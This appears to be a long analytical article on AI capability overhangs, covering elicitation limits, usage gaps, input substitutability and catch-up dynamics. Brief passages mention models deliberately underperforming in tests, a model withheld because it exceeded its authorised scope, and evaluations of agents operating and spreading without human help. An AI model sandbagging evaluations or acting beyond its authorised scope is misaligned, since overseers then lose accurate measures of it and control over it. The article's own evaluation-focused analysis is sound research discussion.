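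The method also uses about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer. Later versions are faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports more than a tenfold reduction in waiting time, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports speeding it up by as much as 12.6 times.

Karan and Du's method did not work as well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 120 AIME problems, on which reinforcement learning had raised a small model's first-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The method gave no consistent improvement, and more answers ended in repetition or without a result.

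Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers but took a token from the trained model wherever the two models' first choices differed. They differed at about 4% of positions, and replacing those tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain on its own. But a rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas, to imitate the trained model's pauses to check its work, reduced success to 4.5%.

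The base model can therefore do most of the writing, but the borrowed 4% can still carry a good deal of guidance, because the answers averaged 6,217 tokens and so contained about 250 borrowed ones each. The score was 18.4% with the borrowed tokens, compared with 14.7% when the base model's own first choice was used at the same places. Within 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues say this does not show that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never have produced.

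#### The case for new abilities

Other researchers think reinforcement learning does add abilities. In 2025, one group argued that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve, and another argued that models learn new skills by combining old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites experiments in which training made models substantially more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. It attributes this to the model getting better at small steps, which it can then combine into solutions that the base model did not produce.

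Suppose, for example, that a problem requires five steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem on average once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 59% of the time. This would count as a new ability under Yue and colleagues' test, but not under a test with a million attempts.

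Testers choose how many attempts to allow, and Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. They chose numbers of attempts that a tester can practically run. This is reasonable, but it makes the line between a new ability and a hidden one depend on the tester's resources.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 patterns of activity inside the network that reinforcement learning seemed to have built from scratch. Some respond to the phrase introducing a final answer, and others to "we can write" before an equation. These examples look more like habits of presentation than new mathematical abilities.

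A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the effect depends on how close a problem is to the limit of what the base model can do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on artificial tasks. Reinforcement learning improved only models that already produced some complete solutions. It brought large gains once a model had been taught to combine the individual steps as well as perform them, but did not help models that knew only the steps.

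This makes sense, because the algorithm can only reinforce successes that occur. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts has a 34% chance of at least one success, but a model that succeeds once in 10,000 has less than a 0.1% chance. Reinforcement learning probably brings out existing abilities in many published experiments, but this does not mean that it can never do more.

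The overhang can be measured more clearly by setting a compute budget and counting any gain achieved within it as elicitation, whether or not the abilities were new. Reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models, so its gains count as elicitation under a 1% budget. When xAI spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, it far exceeded such a budget, so those gains do not count.

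### Why testers can find only a minimum

A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because another prompt, another harness or more attempts might bring the ability out. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, there are about 10^96 different prompts of 20 tokens, and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Models may also perform below their ability in tests, by accident or because their training has led them to hold back.

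A tester can therefore say that the overhang is at least a certain size, but has no good way to set an upper limit. The exception is a test on which the model already scores almost 100%, as Astra did with the Provider Adapter, because the score can't rise much further. But that limit applies only to the test, and the model may have hidden abilities that the test does not cover.

Elicitation overhang matters most for dangerous abilities, where a low score may persuade a developer to release a model. In 2023, researchers at the organisation that became METR built four kinds of agent and tested whether they could operate and spread without human help. The agents could find a password in a computer's files, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. A better harness might have changed that result, so evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute need to try hard to improve a model's performance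 before they can treat its failures as evidence that it lacks an ability.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators use the best techniques available, treat the result as a minimum, and add a safety buffer for techniques not yet discovered. They give the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and treated a danger threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

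Evaluators could also express the buffer as a compute-equivalent gain. If they expect later techniques to improve a model as much as ten times the training compute would, they can ask what a model trained with that much compute could do. The factor of ten is a guess about future discoveries, and a technique that helps with one dangerous task may produce a far larger gain than the average.

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can use a smaller buffer, because it can monitor how people use the model and restrict access when someone finds a dangerous technique. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, so the buffer has to cover any technique that people discover later.

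## Deployment overhang: what systems can do and what people use

In a deployment overhang, a developer has already built an ability and shown that it works, but its use lags behind because people have not adopted the system or the developer has not released it. The gap can close without anyone discovering a better prompt or training method. It is hard to measure because test scores only approximate what people could do with a system, and most detailed figures on what they do with it come from the companies that sell it.

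### OpenAI's sevenfold gap

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures the gap between what AI tools can do and how people typically use them by comparing power users with typical users. Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, power users at the 95th percentile use seven times more "thinking capabilities" than the median user. OpenAI measured this by counting reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working towards an answer, per monthly user.

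The figure therefore compares two kinds of customer and does not measure what the model can do, as OpenAI concedes in a footnote. Power users got almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message, so they probably also sent more than twice as many messages. Almost any product has heavy users. A household at the 95th percentile of oven use may bake several times as often as the median household, but the median household isn't necessarily missing much.

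OpenAI considers its figure an underestimate, because it leaves out the most expensive subscriptions and most use by programmers. Its own employees use 15 times as much as the typical Plus subscriber, though few people have jobs like theirs. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, quotes Friar, the company's finance chief, as saying that frontier users use "seven times the amount of intelligence". This overstates the difference, because they use seven times as many reasoning tokens, and the returns to longer reasoning diminish quickly.

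OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that the leading ones used three times as many reasoning tokens per subscriber as the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. These differences may come mainly from who subscribes in each country. As OpenAI acknowledges, where $20 is a large share of a monthly income, only people with a serious use for ChatGPT are likely to pay it.

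*How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) defines the overhang differently, as the gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. Osborne is a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments. His definition compares users with each other, so there would be no overhang if everyone used the tools equally little.

OpenAI's report recommends that countries use AI more deeply and then offers them the company's own programmes for schools, health services and cybersecurity, so its commercial interest is plain. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* noted that Microsoft was also presenting users, rather than models, as the bottleneck. The claim may still be true, but usage figures from a company that sells AI are weak evidence for it.

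### Anthropic's measure of autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds "a significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The main evidence comes from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic measured how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median is about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

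The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that existing models could already have worked alone for longer. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the overhang was. The company was also improving the product, so some of the increase may be due to better elicitation. Long runs aren't always useful either, and slow or excessive work accounted for 17% of the interruptions that Anthropic analysed.

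Anthropic warns against comparing the 45 minutes with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, because METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, while Anthropic's is the time the agent ran.

New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they still seem to be watching its work. Part of the gap may therefore come from trust that people build with practice, although people who distrust the agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions.

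### Weak products or unready systems

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans suspects that people talk of a capability gap to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit, meaning that OpenAI has not yet found a product people want to use all the time. Only 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of fewer than three a day. Evans argues that if people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT on an average day, a better model may not help, because a chatbot may be the wrong product for their work.

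Evans also says that these users come a couple of times a week at most, but the figures don't show this, since someone who sends 900 messages a year could use ChatGPT on most days. His main criticism is more convincing, and OpenAI partly concedes it by planning to close the gap with better products. But a good model can also go unused because the product is poor. Programming supports this reading, since a later study by Anthropic found that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Evans expects much of the value of AI to come from products that nobody has invented yet. He and OpenAI mostly disagree about what causes the gap and who will profit from closing it.

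heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes an objection that would shrink the overhang itself: AI may not yet be ready for use everywhere. The German technology site adds that using more reasoning tokens doesn't prove that anyone is more productive. OpenAI worries that 19% of ChatGPT's business users have never tried its data analysis, but some of them may have no data to analyse.

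OpenAI's report includes a survey of 9,000 workers, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time, and a test of professional tasks, in which GPT-5.2 matched experts on about 70%. The survey can't show whether the features saved the time or whether people with suitable work chose the features. The test is better evidence of ability, but an employer still has to check the results to find the other 30%, and saves no time if checking takes as long as doing the work.

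### What firms use and what they gain

Independent surveys find wide but mostly shallow use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17–20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of firms that use AI do so in only one to three business functions. Only about 10% of the businesses surveyed responded, so the figures could be somewhat off.

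Estimates of AI use also depend heavily on the survey question. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and started asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put the share of firms using AI at 11% and falling, with larger employers counting for more. Shortly afterwards, the working paper version of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) put a similarly weighted share at 32% and the unweighted share at 18%. Most of the apparent rise from 11% to 32% probably comes from the new wording.

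At the other extreme, The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on 2,473 owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs business programme and are unlikely to be typical. Even in this group, only 18% of the firms using AI had fully integrated it into their core operations.

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey. Among organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, the share using agents beyond pilot projects rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but the share reporting any effect on their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37%. Where profit is unaffected, firms may be using AI badly, or the individual gains may be smaller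 than people think.

Software development shows where such gains can disappear. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows its estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

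| Output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the people who still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this low means that extra code is of little use without extra human effort. With equal weights, which are an assumption made for this example, a single stage looks like this:

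*Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

Here *X* is the code coming in, *H* is human effort and *Y* is the finished output, and all three start at 1. The exponent of −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%.

The extra releases have not brought more use either. New apps became more common in three of four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. Many of the apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that firms write for themselves. That could matter, because 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy some software because they could build it with AI.

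### Evidence that an ability is unused

An ability is unused if people could get more finished work from the same model by changing how they use it. If they can get more only from a better model, the old one probably wasn't good enough. The clearest test would be to keep the model fixed, give training or a reorganised workflow to randomly chosen teams, and measure the finished work after all checking and correction.

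The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's running times grew steadily between model releases, which suggests that the models had unused ability. The gains that Demirer and colleagues measured followed the timing of major model launches, which suggests that developers were waiting for better tools. Both explanations could be right, since people may trust an agent with longer tasks before those tasks add much to their output.

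Demirer and colleagues also cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. Those tools are now old, but the trial shows that a model can do well on programming tests and still slow its users down. Among the McKinsey respondents whose organisations gained most from AI, nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. This fits the idea that other organisations leave some of AI's ability unused, but the successful group included only 92 respondents, and well-run firms may be better at both redesigning workflows and benefiting from AI.

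Overhang is hardest to judge at firms that don't use AI. Poets & Quants (2026), a site about business education, reports that 61.6% of these firms say AI isn't applicable to their business. Those that are right have no overhang, but if some have never looked into it, their overhang may be among the largest.

### Models that developers withhold

Users can't close the gap if the developer doesn't release the model. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Developers can also release a model but withhold some of its abilities. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cybersecurity abilities.

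Sometimes a developer withholds a model but publishes its results. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by a model that was not available to the public (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Outside mathematicians can use these results, many of which come with proofs that a computer can check, but they can't ask the model their own questions.

The size of this overhang depends on whose use we count. It may be small for the developer's own staff, who can work with the model before anyone else, and large for the public. It also depends on why the developer is holding the model back. If the developer only has to decide to release it, the ability is ready and unused. An agent that exceeds its instructions is closer to heise online's case of a system that isn't ready, because the developer may have to train it further or add new safeguards before anyone can rely on it.

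### How a wide gap can close suddenly

Society can experience a jump even if the technology improves smoothly. Suppose a developer's best model improves by the same amount every month. The public would get twelve small improvements a year if the developer released every version, but would get the whole year's progress at once if it released only the twelfth.

Obstacles that many firms share can have a similar effect on systems already on sale. Adoption rises gradually when each firm delays for its own reasons, but if the same regulation or missing feature holds them all back, they can start together once the regulation is lifted or the feature is added. In software, the shared obstacle might be human review. If an AI system could review and release code reliably, the number of releases might rise from 1.3 times the original level towards 2.8 times, even if AI became no better at writing code.

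Other limits would slow this down. Reorganising work takes time. Electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity, according to EIG, an American policy institute. Running the models also takes chips. If every typical Plus subscriber became a power user, OpenAI would have to produce about seven times as many reasoning tokens for them, so the gap can close quickly only if there is also an inference overhang. About a fifth of the organisations in McKinsey's survey have already limited their use of AI because of costs.

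American firms expected AI use to rise gradually, from 18% of firms in early 2026 to about 22% by the autumn. Such forecasts have been fairly reliable, since the Federal Reserve found that adoption in mid-2025 matched what firms had predicted six months earlier. But firms can't allow for a change they don't expect, such as the release of a model that its developer had been holding back.

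## Whether inputs can replace one another

A deployment overhang can disappear quickly only if there are enough chips to run the models for everyone who wants them. Similarly, extra chips may add little until developers have more data, and extra researchers may add little until they have more chips. Nathan Barnard argued in a December 2022 post, which GreaterWrong lists under "computing overhang", that overhangs depend on whether algorithms, compute and data are substitutes or complements.

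Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other. They are complements if each needs the other to be useful. Barnard's example of complements is sewing machines and workers. A workshop with five of each gains nothing from a sixth machine until it hires a sixth worker. Until then, the extra machine is a small overhang.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another, can be measured by how buyers respond to prices. Suppose compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to data. If developers who want the same result at the lowest cost then use 2% more compute per unit of data, the elasticity is 2. It is zero for sewing machines and workers, because the cheapest mix is one machine per worker whatever the prices, and infinite for perfect substitutes.

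Economists often use this formula:

*C = (aK^r + (1 − a)D^r)^(1/r)*

Here *C* is capability, *K* is compute, *D* is data, and *a* is the weight given to compute. The number *r* sets how easily the inputs replace each other, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − *r*). The earlier example of code and human effort used the same formula with *r* = −3.

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and compute and data both start at 1, so capability is also 1. A developer first gets ten times as much compute and later ten times as much data.

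| Value of r | Elasticity | Capability after tenfold compute | Further gain from tenfold data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | Infinite | 5.5 | 1.8 times |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.5 times |
| Strict complements | 0 | 1 | 10 times |

Capability ends at 10 in every row, but the gain comes at different times. With substitutes, the developer gets much of the benefit as soon as the chips arrive, so little surplus builds up. With complements, the chips add little until the data arrive, so a larger surplus builds up. When *r* is −1, the new data multiply capability by 5.5, compared with 1.8 without the extra chips.

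Barnard draws the line between substitutes and complements at an elasticity of 1, where ten times as much data multiplies capability by 3.2 whether or not the compute grows first. But he also describes complements as inputs that make each other more productive, which can be true at elasticities above 1 as well. At an elasticity of 2, for example, ten times as much data adds 3.3 units of capability before the compute grows and 5.7 units afterwards, but it multiplies capability by 4.3 before and only 2.3 afterwards. His dividing line is therefore correct only for people who measure progress by how many times capability multiplies, as most forecasters do.

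When *r* is below zero, there is also a limit to how far increasing one input alone can raise capability. At *r* = −1, no amount of compute can raise capability above 2 until the developer gets more data.

Barnard places the overhang in the input nobody has improved, because further progress has to come from there. Most writers would place it in the abundant input, because something else is needed to make that input useful. Both describe the same gap, much as "hardware overhang" and "algorithmic overhang" often do.

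He was interested in policies that would steer developers towards making progress with more compute rather than better algorithms. He thought this would leave fewer groups able to build transformative AI, make a very fast takeoff less likely and give people more warning. If compute and algorithms are substitutes, making compute cheaper would encourage developers to rely on it. If they are complements, cheaper compute also makes better algorithms more valuable, and the policy could create a surplus of compute that a new algorithm would suddenly put to use.

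### Model size and training data

For language models, researchers can check the relationship between two inputs, the size of the model and the amount of training data. They fit a scaling law to the results of many training runs:

*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

*L* is the model's error in predicting the next token, *N* is its number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The constants *A* and *B* set the size of the other two parts of the error, and *α* and *β* determine how quickly those parts shrink as the model and the data grow.

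Suppose, with invented numbers, that *E* is 1.7, that the other two parts are 0.2 each, and that a tenfold increase in either input halves the part that depends on it. The error starts at 2.1. With the same data, a model with ten times the parameters has an error of 2.0, and one with a hundred times has an error of 1.95. Adding parameters can never bring the error below *E + B/D^β*, which is 1.9 here, because the part that depends on data stays at 0.2.

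A developer can reach an error of 1.9 by increasing both inputs tenfold, which takes about a hundred times the compute. Using that compute to train a model a hundred times larger on the same data would only reduce the error to 1.95. A developer with plenty of chips but no new text therefore can't realize some of their potential without more data or a better way of learning from old data.

The scaling law has the same form as the economists' formula, with *r* = −*α*, if *α* and *β* are equal and capability is measured as the factor by which both inputs would have to grow to give the same error. In the example, *α* is about 0.3, so the elasticity is about 0.77. Increasing the parameters tenfold with the same data then reduces the error as much as increasing both inputs 2.6-fold.

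Barnard thought this relationship was closer to perfect complements than to perfect substitutes, because the error levels off when only one input grows. But the error levels off in this way whenever *r* is below zero. Any *α* between 0 and 1 gives an elasticity between 0.5 and 1, so model size and data are complements that can partly replace each other.

Someone who looks only at the raw error could miss the surplus. In the example, ten times as much data reduces the error by 0.1 for both the original model and one a hundred times larger. But that reduction is 25% of the error that training can remove for the original model, and 40% for the larger one.

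### Algorithms and compute

The usual measure of effective compute assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, because it treats a better algorithm as multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. The MIT experiments suggest that the Transformer's advantage grows with the scale of training. If so, the usual measure is too simple, and the algorithm and compute were complements over the range tested.

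Spending patterns also fit the idea that algorithms and compute are complements. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* notes that investment in computers for training and running models has risen rapidly while algorithms have improved. But this is weak evidence about the elasticity, because better algorithms also make AI cheaper, so developers may be buying more chips just because they have many more customers. Epoch AI also says demand for hardware could eventually level off, as demand for smartphones did.

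### Whether chips limit AI research

Finding new algorithms takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, labour would become plentiful while the supply of chips stayed much the same. How quickly developers could then release an algorithmic overhang depends on how well labour can replace experiments. With more labour, they might design better experiments and need fewer of them, but they may still have to test their ideas on large models. Tadepalli's model leaves out limits on experimental compute, so although progress became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations, they do not show whether a shortage of compute would prevent this.

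Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate this elasticity for leading AI companies. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

*θ × A^φ × F^λ*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *θ* is a constant. *F* is research effort, which combines compute and labour using the economists' formula. The number *φ* reflects how earlier discoveries affect later ones, and a low value means that ideas quickly become harder to find. The number *λ* is at most 1 and allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel.

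Whitfill and Wu then suppose that an AI system can fully replace human researchers. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, and the copies find still better algorithms. The table shows when this would lead to explosive growth with a fixed number of chips. In the table, *γ* is the weight given to compute.

| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for explosive growth |
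|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

Suppose that *φ* is 0.5, *λ* is 0.7 and *γ* is 0.5. The left side is then 1.2 if the elasticity is above 1, 0.85 if it equals 1, and 0.5 if it is below 1, so growth is explosive only in the first case. If the elasticity is below 1, explosive growth requires *φ* itself to be above 1, and then a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

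#### Two estimates that disagree

They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during this period, and they measured how much more research compute per employee the companies used in response. The estimate was 2.58, which means that when labour becomes twice as expensive relative to compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee, so the two inputs are good substitutes.

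Whitfill and Wu then measured the compute input as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. These experiments needed more compute as the models grew. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that this estimate could therefore be "badly wrong".

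The ratio may also be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the researcher You (2025) that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. That would leave nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, not a third as much. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

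The estimate based on raw compute also changed a good deal when Whitfill and Wu varied the data. It was 1.49 (standard error 0.67) from 2020 onwards, and 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 would make the inputs complements. The estimate based on large experiments stayed near or below zero in all their checks.

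Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill also say, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. AI companies could help by publishing how much compute they use for different kinds of research.

The two estimates have different implications for algorithmic overhang. If labour can replace compute, many AI researchers could quickly find better methods using the chips developers already have. If every new idea needs a test on a large model, the same researchers would mostly produce untested ideas. These could accumulate for months or years, until a new data centre provided enough chips to test them.

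#### How high the ceiling is

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from an objection by Epoch AI. The objection uses an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which corresponds to an *r* of about −0.4. At that value, with equal weights and fixed compute, even unlimited research labour could speed up progress only about sixfold. Other estimates from the wider economy put the maximum speed-up at between 2 and 100 times.

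Forethought thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible, because unlimited numbers of excellent researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software. It considers an *r* between −0.2 and 0 most likely. The next table shows the pace of progress the formula predicts, relative to today's.

| Research labour multiplied by | r = −0.4 | r = −0.2 | r close to 0 |
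|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

Forethought says that the exact value of *r* within its preferred range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the value seems to matter earlier in the table, where the pace with a thousand times the labour is already three times higher at *r* close to 0 than at −0.2.

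Economic estimates are a poor guide to such large changes. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers rather than better ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best.

A more persuasive argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs grow, so the ceiling no longer applies. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for explosive growth would become *φ* + *λ* > 1 even if the inputs were complements.

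This works only as long as researchers can learn from experiments that don't grow with the best models. If they have to test ideas near the size of the largest training run, better algorithms let them train larger models but not run more of these tests. Forethought replies that the number of such tests the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. But companies also hired many more researchers in those years, and some of the measured progress probably came from using more compute, so the steady pace is weaker evidence than it seems.

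#### A surplus that may already exist

In the forum discussion of Forethought's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one commenter objected that the formula also limits what compute can do without labour. The commenter said that compute for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet in 2012, and research labour by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a severe bottleneck.

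The commenter added that more labour would surely have helped three or four years earlier, when companies had a hundredth of the compute. If labour and compute are strong complements, the chips added since then must have created "a sort of compute overhang", and more labour alone could now speed up progress more than a hundredfold. Sceptics use the assumption of strong complementarity to argue against rapid progress in software, but it would also imply that AI researchers could put a very large reserve of compute to use.

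Forethought's author found this a compelling objection to the version with raw compute, and became more confident that *r* is above −0.2. But the number of large experiments has probably not grown at all, while research labour has grown perhaps tenfold after adjusting for duplicated effort and declining quality. If those are the relevant inputs, the gap between them has not grown enough to create such a surplus. The author also pointed out that companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and that those researchers keep asking for more compute, which suggests that neither input is idle.

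The author tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Forethought has also warned that training each new generation of models could take months, which would slow progress even if compute for experiments were plentiful.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9%, though the effect has been increasing. They also note that revenue from better AI can pay for more chips and data, so the supply of these scarce inputs can grow.

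They expect AI to improve some parts of model training much more than others, especially where it is easy to check whether a change worked. Suppose two parts each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient. Total compute falls to 55% of what it was, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that part needed no compute at all, efficiency would only double. If AI later improves the other part tenfold, efficiency rises another 5.5 times. Algorithmic progress could therefore come in spurts, with a long slowdown before the second improvement.

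## How to tell a jump from a catch-up, and what other technologies show

A spurt of progress after a slow period looks like a jump when compared with the slow period alone, but it may only return capability to its longer-term trend. Whether the release of an overhang counts as a discontinuity therefore depends on which past trend it is compared with.

### Three paths after a release

As an invented example, suppose capability rises by one unit a year until it reaches 10, and a restriction then slows progress to 0.1 units a year for two years. When the restriction ends, capability is at 10.2, while the old trend would have taken it to 12. A year later, the old trend would have reached 13, and capability may be above that level, back at it, or still below it with part of the shortfall made up. The table adds a fourth case, in which progress resumes at the old pace and the shortfall stays the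 same.

| The year after release | Capability | Position against the old line | Rise, in years of progress at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the old line | 14 | 1 year ahead | 38 |
| Returns to the old line | 13 | On the line | 28 |
| Makes up part of the shortfall | 12 | 1 year behind | 18 |
| Resumes the old pace | 11.2 | 1.8 years behind | 10 |

If we extend the nearly flat recent record, the return to the old line looks like 28 years of progress in one year, a jump of 27 years. There is no jump if we extend the old line, which gave 13 all along. Even resuming the old pace, without catching up to the old line, looks like a jump of nine years against the recent record.

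Firms and governments adapt to the systems they have recently seen, so a rise of 2.8 units in a year may surprise them even if it only restores the old trend. But the old trend is a better baseline than the recent pace for judging whether the slow period led to extra progress or only delayed it. Only the first path ends with higher capability than there would have been without the restriction.

### How quickly the gap closes

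A simple model separates the size of an overhang from the speed of its release. Let *G* be the overhang, measured in years of normal progress. Suppose that developers close it at a rate proportional to its size:

*dG/dt = −G/T*

Here *T* is the time they need to close about 63% of the gap. If ordinary progress of one unit a year continues alongside, total progress *t* years after release is

*t + G₀ × (1 − e^(−t/T))*

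where *G₀* is the gap at the moment of release. The next table uses a gap of 2.

| T | Pace at the moment of release | Progress in three months | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 21 units a year | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 years | 5 units a year | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 2 units a year | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The same two units are eventually released in all three rows. When *T* is 0.1 years, three months bring more than two years of normal progress. When *T* is two years, progress is never more than twice as fast as normal, and an observer might think that developers were having an unusually productive year.

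A *T* of 0.1 years is about five weeks, which might suit a better harness for a model people already use. Any release that needs a large training run or a new data centre will take longer. It will also come in steps, because a new model appears all at once, so the smooth curve only approximates it.

The size of *G₀* determines which of the three paths capability follows. If capability has fallen two years behind the old line, a gap of 2 brings it back to the line, a smaller gap leaves it below, and a larger gap takes it above.

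### What sets the gap after a period of restraint

A legal limit on training runs could leave such a gap. Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts, compares two simplified accounts of a laboratory that stops making larger training runs and later resumes. In one, the laboratory catches up with an underlying curve, so a two-year pause leaves a *G₀* of 2. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so *G₀* is zero and the two years are permanently lost. Stein-Perlman expected the actual outcome to fall between the two but didn't know where.

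Feedback makes a full catch-up less likely. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, attracts researchers, helps them with their work and produces data about how people use it. A laboratory that stops improving its models loses some of these benefits, so it resumes with fewer resources than uninterrupted progress would have given it. Alarming new abilities could turn the public against AI and slow progress, but Stein-Perlman judged that, on balance, the feedback speeds up progress. If a halt covered only deployment, laboratories could keep learning from the models they train, so more of the potential for catch-up would remain.

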